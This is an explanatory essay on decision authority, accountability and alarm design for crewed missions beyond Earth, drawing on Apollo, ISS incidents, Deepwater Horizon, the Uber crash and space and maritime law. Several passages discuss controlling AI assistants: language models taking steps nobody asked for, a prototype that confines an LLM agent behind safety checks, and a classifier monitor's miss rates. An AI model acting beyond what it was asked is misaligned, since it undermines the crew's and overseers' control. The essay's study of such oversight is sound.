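During Apollo 16, live oversight from Earth caught small mistakes. As the crew finished their first moonwalk, controllers watching the video noticed loose straps on one astronaut's tool harness and told his crewmate to secure them before they snagged. Later they stopped the crew from doing something that would have brought more dust into the cabin. With a six-second one-way delay, that warning would have arrived at least 12 seconds after the crew began, and the dust might already have been inside. Neither mistake would have been a disaster, but Parisi and colleagues suggest that many small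 ones could add up over a long stay. They say that nobody has yet studied the consequences.

### The Apollo 13 power-up

Apollo 13 had much less room for delay. After an explosion crippled the main ship, controllers believed that one of its fuel cells had 18 minutes of power left. In that time the crew had to start up the lunar module, their lifeboat, and transfer the navigation data from the main ship's computer. The transfer normally took around 20 minutes. Controllers shortened the procedure as they went and talked three astronauts through it at once, each doing a different critical job.

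In the short transcript excerpt that Parisi and colleagues reproduce, a controller dictates a four-line procedure. Five times, an astronaut asks a question or reads back a step and gets a reply. At Apollo's three-second round trip, waiting for those five replies took 15 seconds. With a 14-second round trip, it would take 70 seconds, almost a minute more, when the normal procedure was already two minutes too long. At the longest Mars delay, it would take more than three and a half hours.

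The crew could have saved time by reading back all four lines together, but a mistake in the first line would have gone uncorrected until the end. The replies would also have arrived while the astronauts were asking about something else. Parisi and colleagues say only that the exchange might break down at delays of 5 to 14 seconds, and nobody has tested it. Even so, a lunar crew should have a short, already checked emergency start-up procedure aboard so that nobody has to dictate one.

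### The cooling loop, on the station and on the way to Mars

The 2013 cooling-loop failure shows how many decisions one fault can require. The only automatic decision on the station was to shut down the pump. Controllers told the crew to continue their normal work. One controller began the restart while others chose which equipment to switch off and which to move to backup cooling. When the loop stayed too cold even with the valve set to bypass cooling completely, controllers began testing the valve, and engineers searched historical and manufacturing records that existed only on the ground. The crew began helping to switch off equipment as their working day ended. Four shifts of specialists worked around the clock for 12 days, and the repair required a spacewalk.

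Parisi and colleagues then replayed the first two hours on paper with a 20-minute one-way delay and a crew of four. Controllers would not risk sending commands without seeing their effects in real time. About 30 alarms sound, and the crew have to sort them. Two people restart the pump, one doing the steps and the other checking, as mission control does. The other two decide what to switch off. All four are now busy, but when the loop keeps getting colder, somebody also has to test the valve by hand and somebody has to keep Earth informed.

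Advice from Earth would arrive late even if controllers worked quickly. In their 2022 slides, Buckland and colleagues allow about 20 minutes for the data to reach Earth, 15 for controllers to work on the problem and 20 for the answer to return, so the crew would receive advice based on data nearly an hour old. Controllers would still be useful for work that can wait, such as searching the valve's records and planning the spacewalk.

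A reasonable way to divide the decisions about this fault would use all four arrangements. Software could group the 30 alarms by common cause and switch off equipment on an agreed list, because the crew can easily switch it on again. The crew, advised by an AI assistant, should decide whether to restart the pump rather than leave that to automation, because running it and leaving it off can both do serious damage. Controllers on Earth can provide the repair plan. Nobody has yet tried this division, or the original replay, with a real crew.

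### Gathering evidence separately from acting

The prototype by Lopez-Francos and colleagues offers a way to write such a division into software. They distinguish epistemic actions, which gather information, from operational actions, which change the vehicle or commit the crew to a serious response. A coordinating AI agent, built on a language model, has some freedom with the first kind and almost none with the second. It works as follows:

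1. A fault detector or a crew member reports something abnormal. Any safing happens separately and does not wait for the agent.
2. A record-keeping program opens a file on the event, listing the possible causes in order of likelihood with the evidence for each. The agent can consult this file, but its conversations with the crew never count as the official state of the vehicle.
3. The agent proposes a way to tell the leading causes apart. It can ask the crew a question, request data or send a robot to look, but it has to choose from a fixed catalogue.
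4. A safety program checks the request against permissions and operating limits, and obtains any confirmation it needs.
5. Another program checks the source, age and quality of whatever comes back. It records a missing reading, a failed attempt and a genuine negative result as three different things.
6. A diagnostic program ranks the causes again. The agent explains to the crew what changed, what is still uncertain and what they could do next.
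7. If the crew approve a change to the vehicle, conventional software with a fixed sequence of steps carries it out. The problem stays open until a separate measurement confirms that it is over.

In the demonstration, based on the station's 2015 ammonia alarm, the safety check rejected sending a person into the suspect module, so a robot went instead. It found no ammonia where it inspected, but the crew stayed isolated because clean air beside one rack doesn't prove that the whole cabin is safe. The software reset the faulty instrument only after the crew approved.

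The main benefit is that a bad idea from the language model usually leads to nothing worse than a wasted inspection. Gathering evidence can still distract the crew with questions, and a robot that has to pass through a hatch to do it could let toxic gas out. The flight version of the scenario sensibly has the robot already inside the sealed module and has the safety program check requests for information as well as requests for action.

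The only evidence for the design is that one run, in which nobody measured human performance. The run began with three possible causes, including the right one. A cause not on the list would be a much harder test, and so would missing, late or contradictory evidence, which the team plans to try next.

### How much authority to give the AI

In 2022 Buckland and colleagues argued that AI alone would not be enough. Wu and Vera had gone further in 2019, calling humans "far superior adaptive problem-solvers" to any current or foreseeable technology. They had good reason at the time, because the decision aids NASA had tried could help only with faults someone had anticipated. Researchers had also scored three troubleshooting cases from an undersea habitat on how well machine learning could handle them, and found none suitable. One case was a laptop that would not charge because its power connector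 was poorly seated.

A general-purpose model in 2026 could suggest a loose connector from a typed description, so those scores are now a poor guide. The best current models can work through long technical problems, write and run their own analysis, and search every manual aboard in the time a person needs to find the right one. In July, Tremper (2026) still judged in *AI is not ready to fly solo in space* that AI was not intelligent enough to handle the unknowns and keep travellers safe. But none of the four arrangements requires AI to fly solo, and an assistant can be useful well before it could replace a crew.

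Reliability remains the bigger difficulty. Language models still give confident wrong answers and sometimes take steps nobody asked for. They may also answer the same question differently when asked again. That inconsistency alone would rule out a high level of automation under the criteria of Proud and colleagues. Lopez-Francos and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving conventional software to rank causes and execute commands.

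A crew also can't count on having the best model with them. The prototype ran on a desktop-sized computer, with a language model of 26 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), far smaller than the leading models. Those run in data centres on Earth, so a Mars crew would face the same signal delay in consulting them as in consulting controllers. The leading models might need almost no time for a problem that takes controllers 15 minutes, but the signals would still take 40 minutes to travel.

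The argument for giving AI more authority is strongest where people are slow or overloaded. If a small cabin like Orion's springs a large leak, asking for approval could use up most of the time available. People also make bad decisions under pressure. Smith, Mott and Williams, in *Robot, Take the Joystick*, interviewed five professionals in space robotics, one of whom worried about operators "grabbing the stick and going haywire". Another said their company let people abort operations so that they would trust the system, although aborting at the wrong moment could raise the risk. Five interviews can't show how common such problems are, but NASA also accounts for this danger in its rules for crewed spacecraft, which require that the crew be able to override the automation except where switching to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe.

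A more intelligent system is no better off than a person if a sensor is wrong and there is no other evidence, and it may only act on the error faster. Wu adds that automation can increase people's workload when something unusual happens, if its designers gave too little thought to the people using it. Some of those interviewed by Smith and colleagues wanted human checks because failures in space can have such serious consequences. A crew that rarely makes decisions may also lose the skill to take over.

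These arguments conflict less than they seem to. The crew should give more weight to a more capable model's advice, and they lose little by asking for it. Its ability is a much weaker reason to let it act without asking, because approval adds only a short wait when somebody can answer in time. Authority to act alone should therefore depend mainly on how much time is available and whether the action can be undone. Planners should give software wide powers over fast, reversible protective actions, many of which conventional programs can handle without a language model.

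NASA's current thinking is close to this. Vera's 2025 slides propose automating as much as is safely possible, using the crew as sensors and flexible problem solvers, and leaving everything that isn't urgent to Earth. They also list capabilities that are still missing, including a way for the crew to inhibit the automation. NASA's rules already require that if losing a function would be catastrophic, it must work without help from Earth.

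The hardest case is a crew who are aboard but cannot answer. Under the design by Lopez-Francos and colleagues, serious actions other than safing need approval whenever a crew is present. When the vehicle is empty, the software may take only approved, reversible actions. Neither rule suits a crew of four unconscious from bad air, and waiting for their approval could kill them. One remedy is a time limit, under which the software requests approval, sounds a louder alarm if nobody replies, and then takes a reversible step that gives the crew more time, such as restoring the airflow or switching to a backup supply. Some emergencies will have no reversible step left, so planners need to agree with the crew before launch on what the software should do in those cases and how long it should wait for an answer.

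## Settling who has authority and who is answerable

Suppose a crew on the way to Mars has the authority to restart a cooling pump. An AI assistant recommends a restart, and the crew member on watch approves it. The software accepts the command because the coolant is above a minimum temperature that controllers on Earth chose before launch. That minimum turns out to be too low, so a heat exchanger freezes and ammonia leaks.

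For a decision like this, planners have to settle who may act, who must act, and who answers for the result. The crew member was allowed to restart the pump, but nobody had to check the minimum first unless the procedures required it. An investigator will probably start with the crew member, whose approval is in the log, although controllers chose the temperature and a company built an assistant that relied on it.

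Mismatches between who may act, who must act and who is answerable cause different problems. If the crew and the controllers may both close a valve but neither must, each can assume that the other has closed it. A watchkeeper who must protect sleeping colleagues, but may not stop a machine without permission from Earth, cannot carry out that duty during a communications blackout. If someone is blamed for a decision that others made, the people who made it have little reason to change it.

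### Who commands the space station

In 2000, the agencies that run the International Space Station agreed on a code of conduct for its crews that divides authority. A flight director on the ground is always in charge of operations. The commander, one of the astronauts, leads the crew and carries out the mission under the flight director's direction. The commander is also responsible for the crew's safety and can change the day's work without asking when something urgent threatens people or equipment.

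Flight rules record decisions that controllers and engineers made before the flight, so that nobody has to argue about them during a fault. According to Tobias and McMillan, the rules put crew safety first, the vehicle second and mission success third. A crew can therefore give up equipment, or even a whole module, to stay alive.

The crew leads in an emergency because the station may be out of radio contact when one begins. NASA calls this principle "Crew is Prime". Tobias and McMillan explain that the crew's response must not depend on any action by mission control, or even on the station's own computers, so the crew also have printed procedures and can check a valve by looking at it. Controllers drop their routine work to support the crew by checking their figures, watching the telemetry and calling in more specialists.

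This is a good starting point for crews further away because it assumes that the link may be down, but it mainly covers the first response. Once the crew have made themselves safe, Tobias and McMillan expect more complex or specialised work to restore the vehicle. On the station, the flight director can direct that work. Near Mars, some of it could not wait for a flight director's reply, so planners of missions there need a second rule for the hours after the first response.

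### Confusion over command on Deepwater Horizon

The drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people. An offshore installation manager was in charge while the rig was attached to a well, and the master, or captain, was in charge when it was under way or in an emergency (Bryant's Maritime Blog, 2011). That night the rig was both attached to a well and in an emergency, so command should have passed from the manager to the master.

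On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, authority did not pass from the manager to the master at once, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011). The master asked the manager for permission to trigger the emergency disconnect, a system meant to free the rig from the well. Professional Mariner reports the Coast Guard's view that confusion over who was in command may have delayed the attempt to disconnect. The Los Angeles Times' *Chaos described as BP hearings resume* (2010) reports testimony that few of the crew knew who was in charge. Even a senior official of Transocean, the rig's owner, did not know the chain of command.

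The inquiry found that Transocean could use two leaders on the rig partly because the Marshall Islands, where the company had registered it, had listed it as the wrong type of vessel. The Coast Guard called this a "clerical error". The rig still had every certificate it needed, so a regulator's approval is weak evidence that a chain of command will work under stress.

Clearer command might not have saved anyone. The explosions had probably already killed the 11 who died, and the rig stayed attached to the well even after the crew triggered the disconnect. The U.S. Coast Guard's *DWH Macondo*, a summary of the investigation, puts the failure to prevent the blowout first and describes the failings of Transocean and its crew as making the disaster harder to limit.

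A site can have two leaders. The space station does, and like the rig, it changes who leads in an emergency. On the station, an alarm sets off the change. Sensors, the crew or mission control can sound it, and the people it alerts, aboard and on the ground, have all practised what follows. On the rig, the change seems to have depended on two men recognising, amid explosions, that one had just taken over from the other. A remote crew needs a trigger that everyone can observe, such as an alarm or a set time without a signal, and the person taking over should not have to ask permission.

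### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes accidents in which blame falls on a person who had only limited control over an automated system. She compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level in a critical tank, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early headlines blamed human error, but managers had tolerated a clogging fault in the pipes for weeks and had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money.

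Elish's second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots misunderstood what was happening. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this plane. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that definition the autopilot had not failed, which left only the pilots to blame.

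Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its technicians largely escaped blame because they could not have known that the machine was malfunctioning, and because months of investigation had pointed to the software by the time the press covered the story. She concludes that misplaced blame is most likely right after a well-publicised accident. An employer would therefore help a remote crew by preserving the evidence early and refusing to name a culprit until investigators had examined it.

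Elish studies how the public assigns blame. She does not claim that operators are blameless, and she accepts that those at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, but she gives no way to measure what share of the blame anyone deserves. *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, da Luz's legal analysis of autonomous shipping, offers a more usable test. It describes a "capability gap", in which someone is responsible for a system without having the information, time, authority and means of intervention to fulfil that responsibility.

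### The Uber safety driver

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself at night in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023).

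The NTSB's official inquiry, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found several problems with the car. Its software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path. When it registered an imminent collision, it delayed hard braking for one second, to avoid reacting to false alarms and to let the driver take over. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. Volvo simulated the crash with that system working, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph before hitting her in the other three.

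Uber's management was also at fault. Fortune (2019) reports that less than five months before the crash, the company had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. The NTSB found that Uber had the tools to check whether its drivers were watching the road but supervised them poorly. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. Her lawyer told the court that with nobody beside her, a crash was only a matter of time.

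The case for holding her to account is nonetheless strong. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down again six seconds before impact and kept her eyes there for five seconds. Records show a television programme streaming to her phone throughout the trip. She first told investigators that she was using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed that she wasn't. Her lawyers later said she was reading work messages on another phone, which would also have taken her eyes off the road.

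Vasquez also had time to stop. At 45 mph the car covered 66 feet a second. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 0.7 g, about the most that Uber allowed its software, needs roughly 200 feet to stop. The car was about 350 feet away when the software first detected Herzberg, and the view was clear, so Vasquez could have hesitated for two seconds and still stopped in time. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

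Vasquez had no capability gap by da Luz's test. She had a clear view, enough time, permission to take over, and a brake pedal, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island were misled by their instruments. The software's failure does little to excuse her, because her job existed only in case it failed. If supervisors could excuse themselves by pointing to the machine's mistake, their duty would protect nobody, including people like Herzberg, who had never agreed to take part in a test.

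The NTSB, however, described prolonged distraction as a typical effect of people coming to trust automation too much. That is a good reason not to punish someone whose mind wanders after an hour of watching nothing happen, but a weaker excuse for playing a television programme. The court was probably right to hold Vasquez responsible for her own conduct, and Elish's idea works better as a criticism of who was not prosecuted. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing causes, but no criminal court considered them.

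An employer can fairly demand attention from a supervisor if the hours, the screens and the machine make that possible. A named senior person should be answerable for whether they do. Otherwise, a crew member who misses a warning after 20 hours awake could end up in Vasquez's position despite being far less to blame.

### The law in space

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each state responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies, and requires it to authorise and continually supervise the private activities. The state that registers a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction over it and the people aboard. On the International Space Station, each partner has jurisdiction over the modules it registered and over its own nationals, so crew members who share a cabin can be under different countries' laws.

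These rules settle which government answers to other governments. They set no limits on working hours or air quality, and they give an injured astronaut no obvious way to claim compensation. The 1972 Liability Convention, which covers damage by spacecraft, excludes harm to the launching state's own citizens and to foreigners taking part in the flight.

Workers therefore depend on national law, which offers limited protection in the United States. The FAA licenses commercial launches and re-entries mainly to protect the public. Congress has largely barred it from making new rules to protect the people aboard until 1 January 2028. The main exception is for designs or practices that have already caused a death or serious injury, or come close to it. Some basic rules exist, for example on breathable air and crew training. Companies must also tell their crews in writing that the government has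 not certified the vehicle as safe. NASA can write stricter requirements into its contracts, so astronauts on NASA missions have protection that a company's own crew may lack.

The main US workplace-safety law, the Occupational Safety and Health Act, lists the places where it applies, which include the states and the outer continental shelf (the seabed where many oil platforms stand) but not space. The Act also does not apply to working conditions that another federal agency regulates. It covers private employees in a control room in Texas, but it is unsettled whether it covers their colleagues in orbit, and no court seems to have ruled on the question. An employer would be wise to apply equivalent standards by contract rather than wait for the law to be settled.

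### The law at sea

Shipping has more detailed rules. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* in May 2026. It applies to cargo ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions, and to the control centres that run them. Every such ship should have a human master, who may work ashore if nobody is aboard. If there are people aboard, the master should be with them. More than one person may serve as master during a voyage, but only one at a time. If the ship can no longer operate within its approved limits, for example because it has lost its communications link, it should enter a safe state that its designers have planned.

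The code covers workers better than space law does. Owners should assess the risks to people aboard and provide enough staff on the ship and ashore to avoid fatigue. Their safety plans should also consider the emotional strain of the work. Remote operators need qualifications at least equal to a seafarer's. But IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* leaves national authorities to decide how seafarers' training and watchkeeping standards apply in a control centre. The committee also saw no need yet for separate rules on how a master may delegate duties.

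The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is voluntary for now. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives 1 January 2032 as the planned start of a binding version. Several delegations thought that date unrealistic and suggested 2036.

One provision of the code could create the capability gap that da Luz warns about. Crew and remote operators should always be ready to take over autonomous functions "without risk to the outcome of the task". Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, questions whether a function can be autonomous if people must oversee it in this way. In practice, no operator can promise a takeover without risk, least of all one responding to alerts from several ships. The code adds that operators should have ample time and information before taking control, and a fair inquiry would check whether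 they did. Da Luz points out that the code does not settle who is liable in court.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to a general law on supervising AI. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Employers must also tell workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

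None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as software that manages workers or helps to run an electricity grid, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. An assistant that diagnoses faults aboard a spacecraft does not clearly fit either group. For now, a 1989 directive matters more than the AI Act for a control room in Rotterdam, because it already makes employers in the EU responsible for their workers' safety in every aspect of the work.

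### One leak under three conditions

Because the law leaves so much undecided, a crew and its controllers need their own written agreement. The table below shows a possible agreement for a leak of 2 mmHg a minute in a Mars ship with several compartments. The crew have 167 minutes of reserve time and must retreat behind a closed hatch when ten remain. An AI assistant compares pressures and recommends which hatch to close next. The table follows the station's rules and extends them to situations they don't cover.

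| Decision | Normal link | Delayed link (44-minute round trip) | No link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close outside valves; stop fans and gas supplies | Software must act at once | Software must act at once | Software must act at once |
| Choose the next hatch to close | Commander must decide; controllers check the assistant's advice live | Commander must decide; a second crew member checks the advice | Commander must decide; a second crew member checks the advice |
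| Stop searching and retreat | Commander must order it; any crew member may if the commander doesn't | Same | Same |
| Reopen the leaking compartment or abandon it for good | Flight director decides; commander may refuse to reopen it | Flight director decides if the crew can safely wait; if not, the commander | Commander, but only if waiting is unsafe; otherwise it stays shut |
| Answer for the result | Commander for actions aboard; flight director for advice and preset limits | Commander for actions aboard; flight director for preset limits and for advice that was wrong when sent | Commander for actions aboard; flight director for preset limits and the crew's preparation |

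The commander leads the search under all three conditions, so losing the link changes little in the first hour. Losing the link matters more for the decision about the compartment, which is hard to undo and can usually wait. A time limit should determine which column applies. If the crew call during an emergency on a normal link and get no reply for, say, one minute, the commander takes over the flight director's decisions without asking anyone.

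When controllers send advice across a delay, they should also state which hatches they believed were closed, and at what time. If the crew close a hatch while the message is on its way, the reserve time can fall, so advice that was right when it was sent may be dangerous when it arrives.

An inquiry should judge the commander on what the crew could have known. The company that built the assistant and the agency that accepted it for the flight should answer for its advice in every case. A crew member who followed bad advice should answer only for whether they checked it as well as the time allowed. For an inquiry to establish this, the ship has to record what the assistant recommended and what was on the screen. The IMO's code sets a minimum of 30 days for such records, which is too short for a crew who may not be home for two years.

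When the link returns, two sets of people may believe they are in charge. The IMO's rules for transferring a ship between control centres are a useful model: only one place can have control at a time, both ends can see which it is, and whoever takes over first gets time to understand the situation. For the leak, the handover could go like this:

1. The commander keeps all authority when the signal returns. Controllers cancel any commands waiting to go out.
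2. The crew send the pressure, the reserve time, the position of every hatch, and a list of what they and the software did and when. They include any advice from the assistant that they rejected.
3. The flight director repeats the main facts back and names the decisions that the ground is ready to take over.
4. The commander checks that those facts are still true and releases the decisions one at a time. Only then does the ship accept commands from Earth on those matters.

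Handing control back to the ground takes a few minutes on a normal link. At the longest Mars delay, the flight director's reply reaches the ship at least 44 minutes after the crew's report, the commander's release reaches Earth after 66 minutes, and the first command from the ground arrives after 88. That is more than half of the time the crew had when the leak began. The commander should therefore keep control of the search until it is over and hand back only decisions that can wait, such as how to repair the hull.

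## Setting alarms that the crew will still heed

A commander can lead the search for a leak only if the crew respond when the alarm sounds. Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond more slowly or less thoroughly after many alarms that were false or needed no action. Serious hazards are so rare that even an excellent detector gives mostly false alarms, and people learn from experience to expect them. Carelessness is rarely the main cause of alert fatigue.

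### Why most alarms are false

The predictive value of an alarm is the share of its alarms that signal a real hazard. It depends on how often the hazard is present (p), how often the detector sounds when it is present (d), and how often the detector sounds when it is absent (f):

predictive value = (d × p) / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose a gas detector checks a cabin's air, and the air is dangerous in 1 check out of 1,000. The detector catches 99% of the dangerous cases and gives a false alarm in 1% of the safe ones. In 100,000 checks, it will catch 99 of the 100 hazards and give 999 false alarms in the 99,900 safe checks. Only about 9% of its 1,098 alarms will be real.

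Making a spacecraft safer increases the share of its alarms that are false. If engineers reduce the hazard until it is present in only 1 check in 10,000, fewer than 1% of the same detector's alarms are real. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) note in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that predictive value, the share of alarms that are real, is often low even for very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds.

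An alarm that is usually false can still be worth obeying. A 9% chance of an ammonia leak, for example, easily justifies stopping the ventilation, because stopping it unnecessarily does little harm. Software can apply that reasoning every time, but a person who has got out of bed for ten false alarms may not.

### Moving the threshold

Most detectors measure something continuous, such as the concentration of a gas, and sound when the reading crosses a threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more hazards. The table shows this tradeoff for the same gas detector over 100,000 checks, 100 of them in dangerous air. The calculation assumes that readings follow a bell curve in both safe and dangerous air, with the same spread but a higher average in dangerous air.

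| Threshold | False alarms | Hazards missed | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 9,990 | fewer than 1 | 1% |
| Low (the example above) | 999 | 1 | 9% |
| High | 100 | 6 | 49% |
| Very high | 10 | 18 | 89% |

Designers usually choose a low threshold because a miss seems worse than a false alarm. Wickens and Colcombe (2007) point out in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* that designers don't always realise that many false alarms create a "cry-wolf effect", in which a person ignores a hazard the detector has caught. At the low threshold in the table, a crew who ignore six of the 99 real alarms will miss seven hazards in all, one more than they would miss at the high threshold if they heeded every alarm.

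AI systems that check other AI systems involve the same trade-off. Claude Code is an AI agent that writes and runs software, and its "auto mode" uses an AI classifier instead of a person to approve or block commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that a fast first check blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a slower second check of the flagged actions cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The miss rate comes from only 52 real cases, so it could be quite inaccurate.

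### What the station's crews hear

The International Space Station sorts its alarms by urgency. Uhlig, a flight director at the European control centre in Germany, describes the classes in roughly these terms:

| Class | Meaning | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency (class 1) | fire, rapid pressure loss or toxic air | the crew, at once |
| Warning (class 2) | an important component has a problem | the crew or controllers, at once |
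| Caution (class 3) | a fault that is not urgent | controllers, unless they are out of contact |
| Advisory | harmless information | nobody |

The station's 660 class 2 alarms come to about 2.4 a month, and Vera's figures give 17 of them for every fault that needed urgent diagnosis. This ratio suggests that most class 2 alarms don't lead to a crisis, and crews presumably learn this. It is not a predictive value, because one fault can set off several alarms and a real alarm can have an easy, known remedy.

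The figure of 660 doesn't include cautions. Uhlig says alarms are common, partly because controllers often trigger them on purpose when they reconfigure a system. On one night shift, a caution indicated that a memory unit in the European laboratory had failed. A backup had already taken over, so the astronauts didn't have to do anything, and controllers spent the rest of the evening reading log files. A crew near Mars can't leave every caution to somebody on Earth, so they would have to deal with more alarms than today's crews do, with fewer people.

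False emergency alarms also happen. The astronaut Scott Tingle (2018) writes in *Captain's Log* that dust often sets off the smoke detectors and that the crew take every alarm seriously. The alarm he describes was the third to sound while he was using the toilet. In November 2009 a false pressure alarm disturbed 12 astronauts soon after they had gone to bed, and controllers took about 45 minutes to confirm that no air was escaping. Moskowitz (2009) reports in *Astronauts Unfazed by False Alarms in Space* that the alarm shut off the ventilation fans, and that this stirred up dust and set off a fire alarm in another part of the station.

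One false alarm can cause another, and each disrupts the station even if nobody loses trust in the alarms. Tobias and McMillan explain that when a fire alarm sounds, the station automatically stops its fans and oxygen generators. If the alarm comes from a particular equipment rack, the station also cuts power to that rack.

The class 2 alarm alternates between a high and a low tone. *Auditory Alarm Design for NASA CEV Applications* (Begault, Godfroy and colleagues, 2007) relays an informal report that a crew member in another module may hear only the low tone and mistake it for a class 3 alarm. The paper suggests giving each class its own rhythm, which people can recognise from further away. It also recommends silent gaps between bursts of sound so that people can think and talk while an alarm is sounding.

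### The ammonia alarm of January 2015

At 2:49 a.m. Houston time on 14 January 2015, a red message in mission control warned of toxic air from an ammonia leak in the International Space Station's Node 2 module. NASA (2018) gives this time in its book on running the station, while NASA's *ISS Daily Summary Report* (2015) gives 3:58 a.m. The Los Angeles Times' *Space station evacuation ends; crew returns to work after ammonia scare* (2015) supports the earlier time, putting the start at about 3 a.m. in Houston.

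Inside the station, water carries heat away from the equipment and passes it to ammonia in a heat exchanger, where only a barrier separates the two fluids. If the barrier fails, ammonia can push into the water loop and raise the amount of liquid there. That night the reading was "off scale", according to the station's programme manager, Mike Suffredini.

The software turned off the fans and closed the vents between modules. The astronaut Samantha Cristoforetti recalls in her log for the European Space Agency that she saw the red light for ammonia, grabbed an oxygen mask and headed for the Russian segment, which has no ammonia in its cooling system. Three colleagues went with her and two were already there. They checked that nobody was missing and closed the hatch.

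A few minutes later, controllers in Houston called it a false alarm. They had found no other signs of a leak, and the evidence pointed to a computer fault. The crew took off their masks, went back and began to put the emergency equipment away. Then controllers ordered them out again, repeating the message three times, because cabin pressure had risen slightly, as it would if ammonia were entering the air.

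This time Cristoforetti thought they might never reopen the hatch. The crew went through the whole procedure and used chemical sampling tubes to confirm that the air in the Russian segment was clean. Controllers on the ground stopped the pump in one of the station's two external ammonia loops and lowered the loop's pressure. They did not vent the ammonia into space, which would have crippled the station for a long time. But equipment began to warm without cooling, so control centres in several countries had to choose what to switch off before it overheated.

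The reason for the second evacuation then also began to look doubtful. CBS News' *Computer glitch briefly triggers fears of ISS ammonia leak* (2015) reports that engineers saw signs that shutting down equipment might have caused the pressure rise. Suffredini said it had looked like "a no-kidding pressure increase" but might have been a normal reaction to the events already under way. Engineers traced the original alarm to one of the station's more than 40 data-handling units, which worked normally after they switched it off and on again.

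Shortly after 2 p.m., about 11 hours after the first alarm, two astronauts in respirators went in to test the air and found no ammonia. NASA's book gives nine hours, perhaps counting from a later point. The crew lost a day's work. They spent the night in the rear modules because ventilation elsewhere was still off.

NASA's book adds that engineers had thought this kind of data fault was not credible. Nobody could have written a procedure for it, and controllers had to work out what the readings meant as they came in.

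Their method of looking for confirming signs is the best way to keep false alarms from outnumbering real ones. Suppose a crew treat a leak as real only when two independent detectors of the kind in the example both sound. Together they catch 98% of leaks and sound falsely in 1 safe check out of 10,000, which raises the predictive value from 9% to 91%. Setting one detector to the very high threshold gives a similar predictive value, but it misses 18 hazards in 100 rather than two.

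This works only if the signs are independent. Two sensors that report through the same data unit can fail together. The pressure rise in 2015 was probably not independent either, if the response to the alarm produced it. A planner should check whether each confirming sign could have been caused by the alarm or the automatic response to it.

Crews should also take cover without waiting for confirmation, and use confirmation to decide when to relax. The missing signs were a good reason to doubt the leak, but they didn't justify taking off the masks. If the leak had been real, four people would have gone back into it after the first all-clear. For toxic gas, the all-clear should be based on measurements of the air in the suspect module, as it was at the end of the second evacuation.

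### How people respond to unreliable alarms

In a laboratory study, *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that about 90% of subjects responded to alarms about as often as they expected the alarms to be true. The other 10% or so responded either to all the alarms or to none.

This habit, called probability matching, is a poor strategy even in simple games. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* gives the example of two buttons, one that pays out 70% of the time and one that pays out 30%. Always pressing the better button wins 70% of the time, while splitting the presses 70 to 30 wins only 58%. The result can be much worse with alarms. A crew who could not tell which of the gas detector's alarms were real, and responded to 9% of them, would respond to about nine of the 99 real ones.

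Unreliable alarms also slow people down and disturb their other work. Getty and colleagues found that people responded more slowly to warnings with a low predictive value. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports driving experiments with a warning sound that was right 80% of the time. The sound helped people spot hazards about 400 milliseconds sooner when its only errors were in timing, but it gave no benefit when the errors included false alarms. The frequency of hazards also differed between the two experiments, so false alarms may not explain the whole difference.

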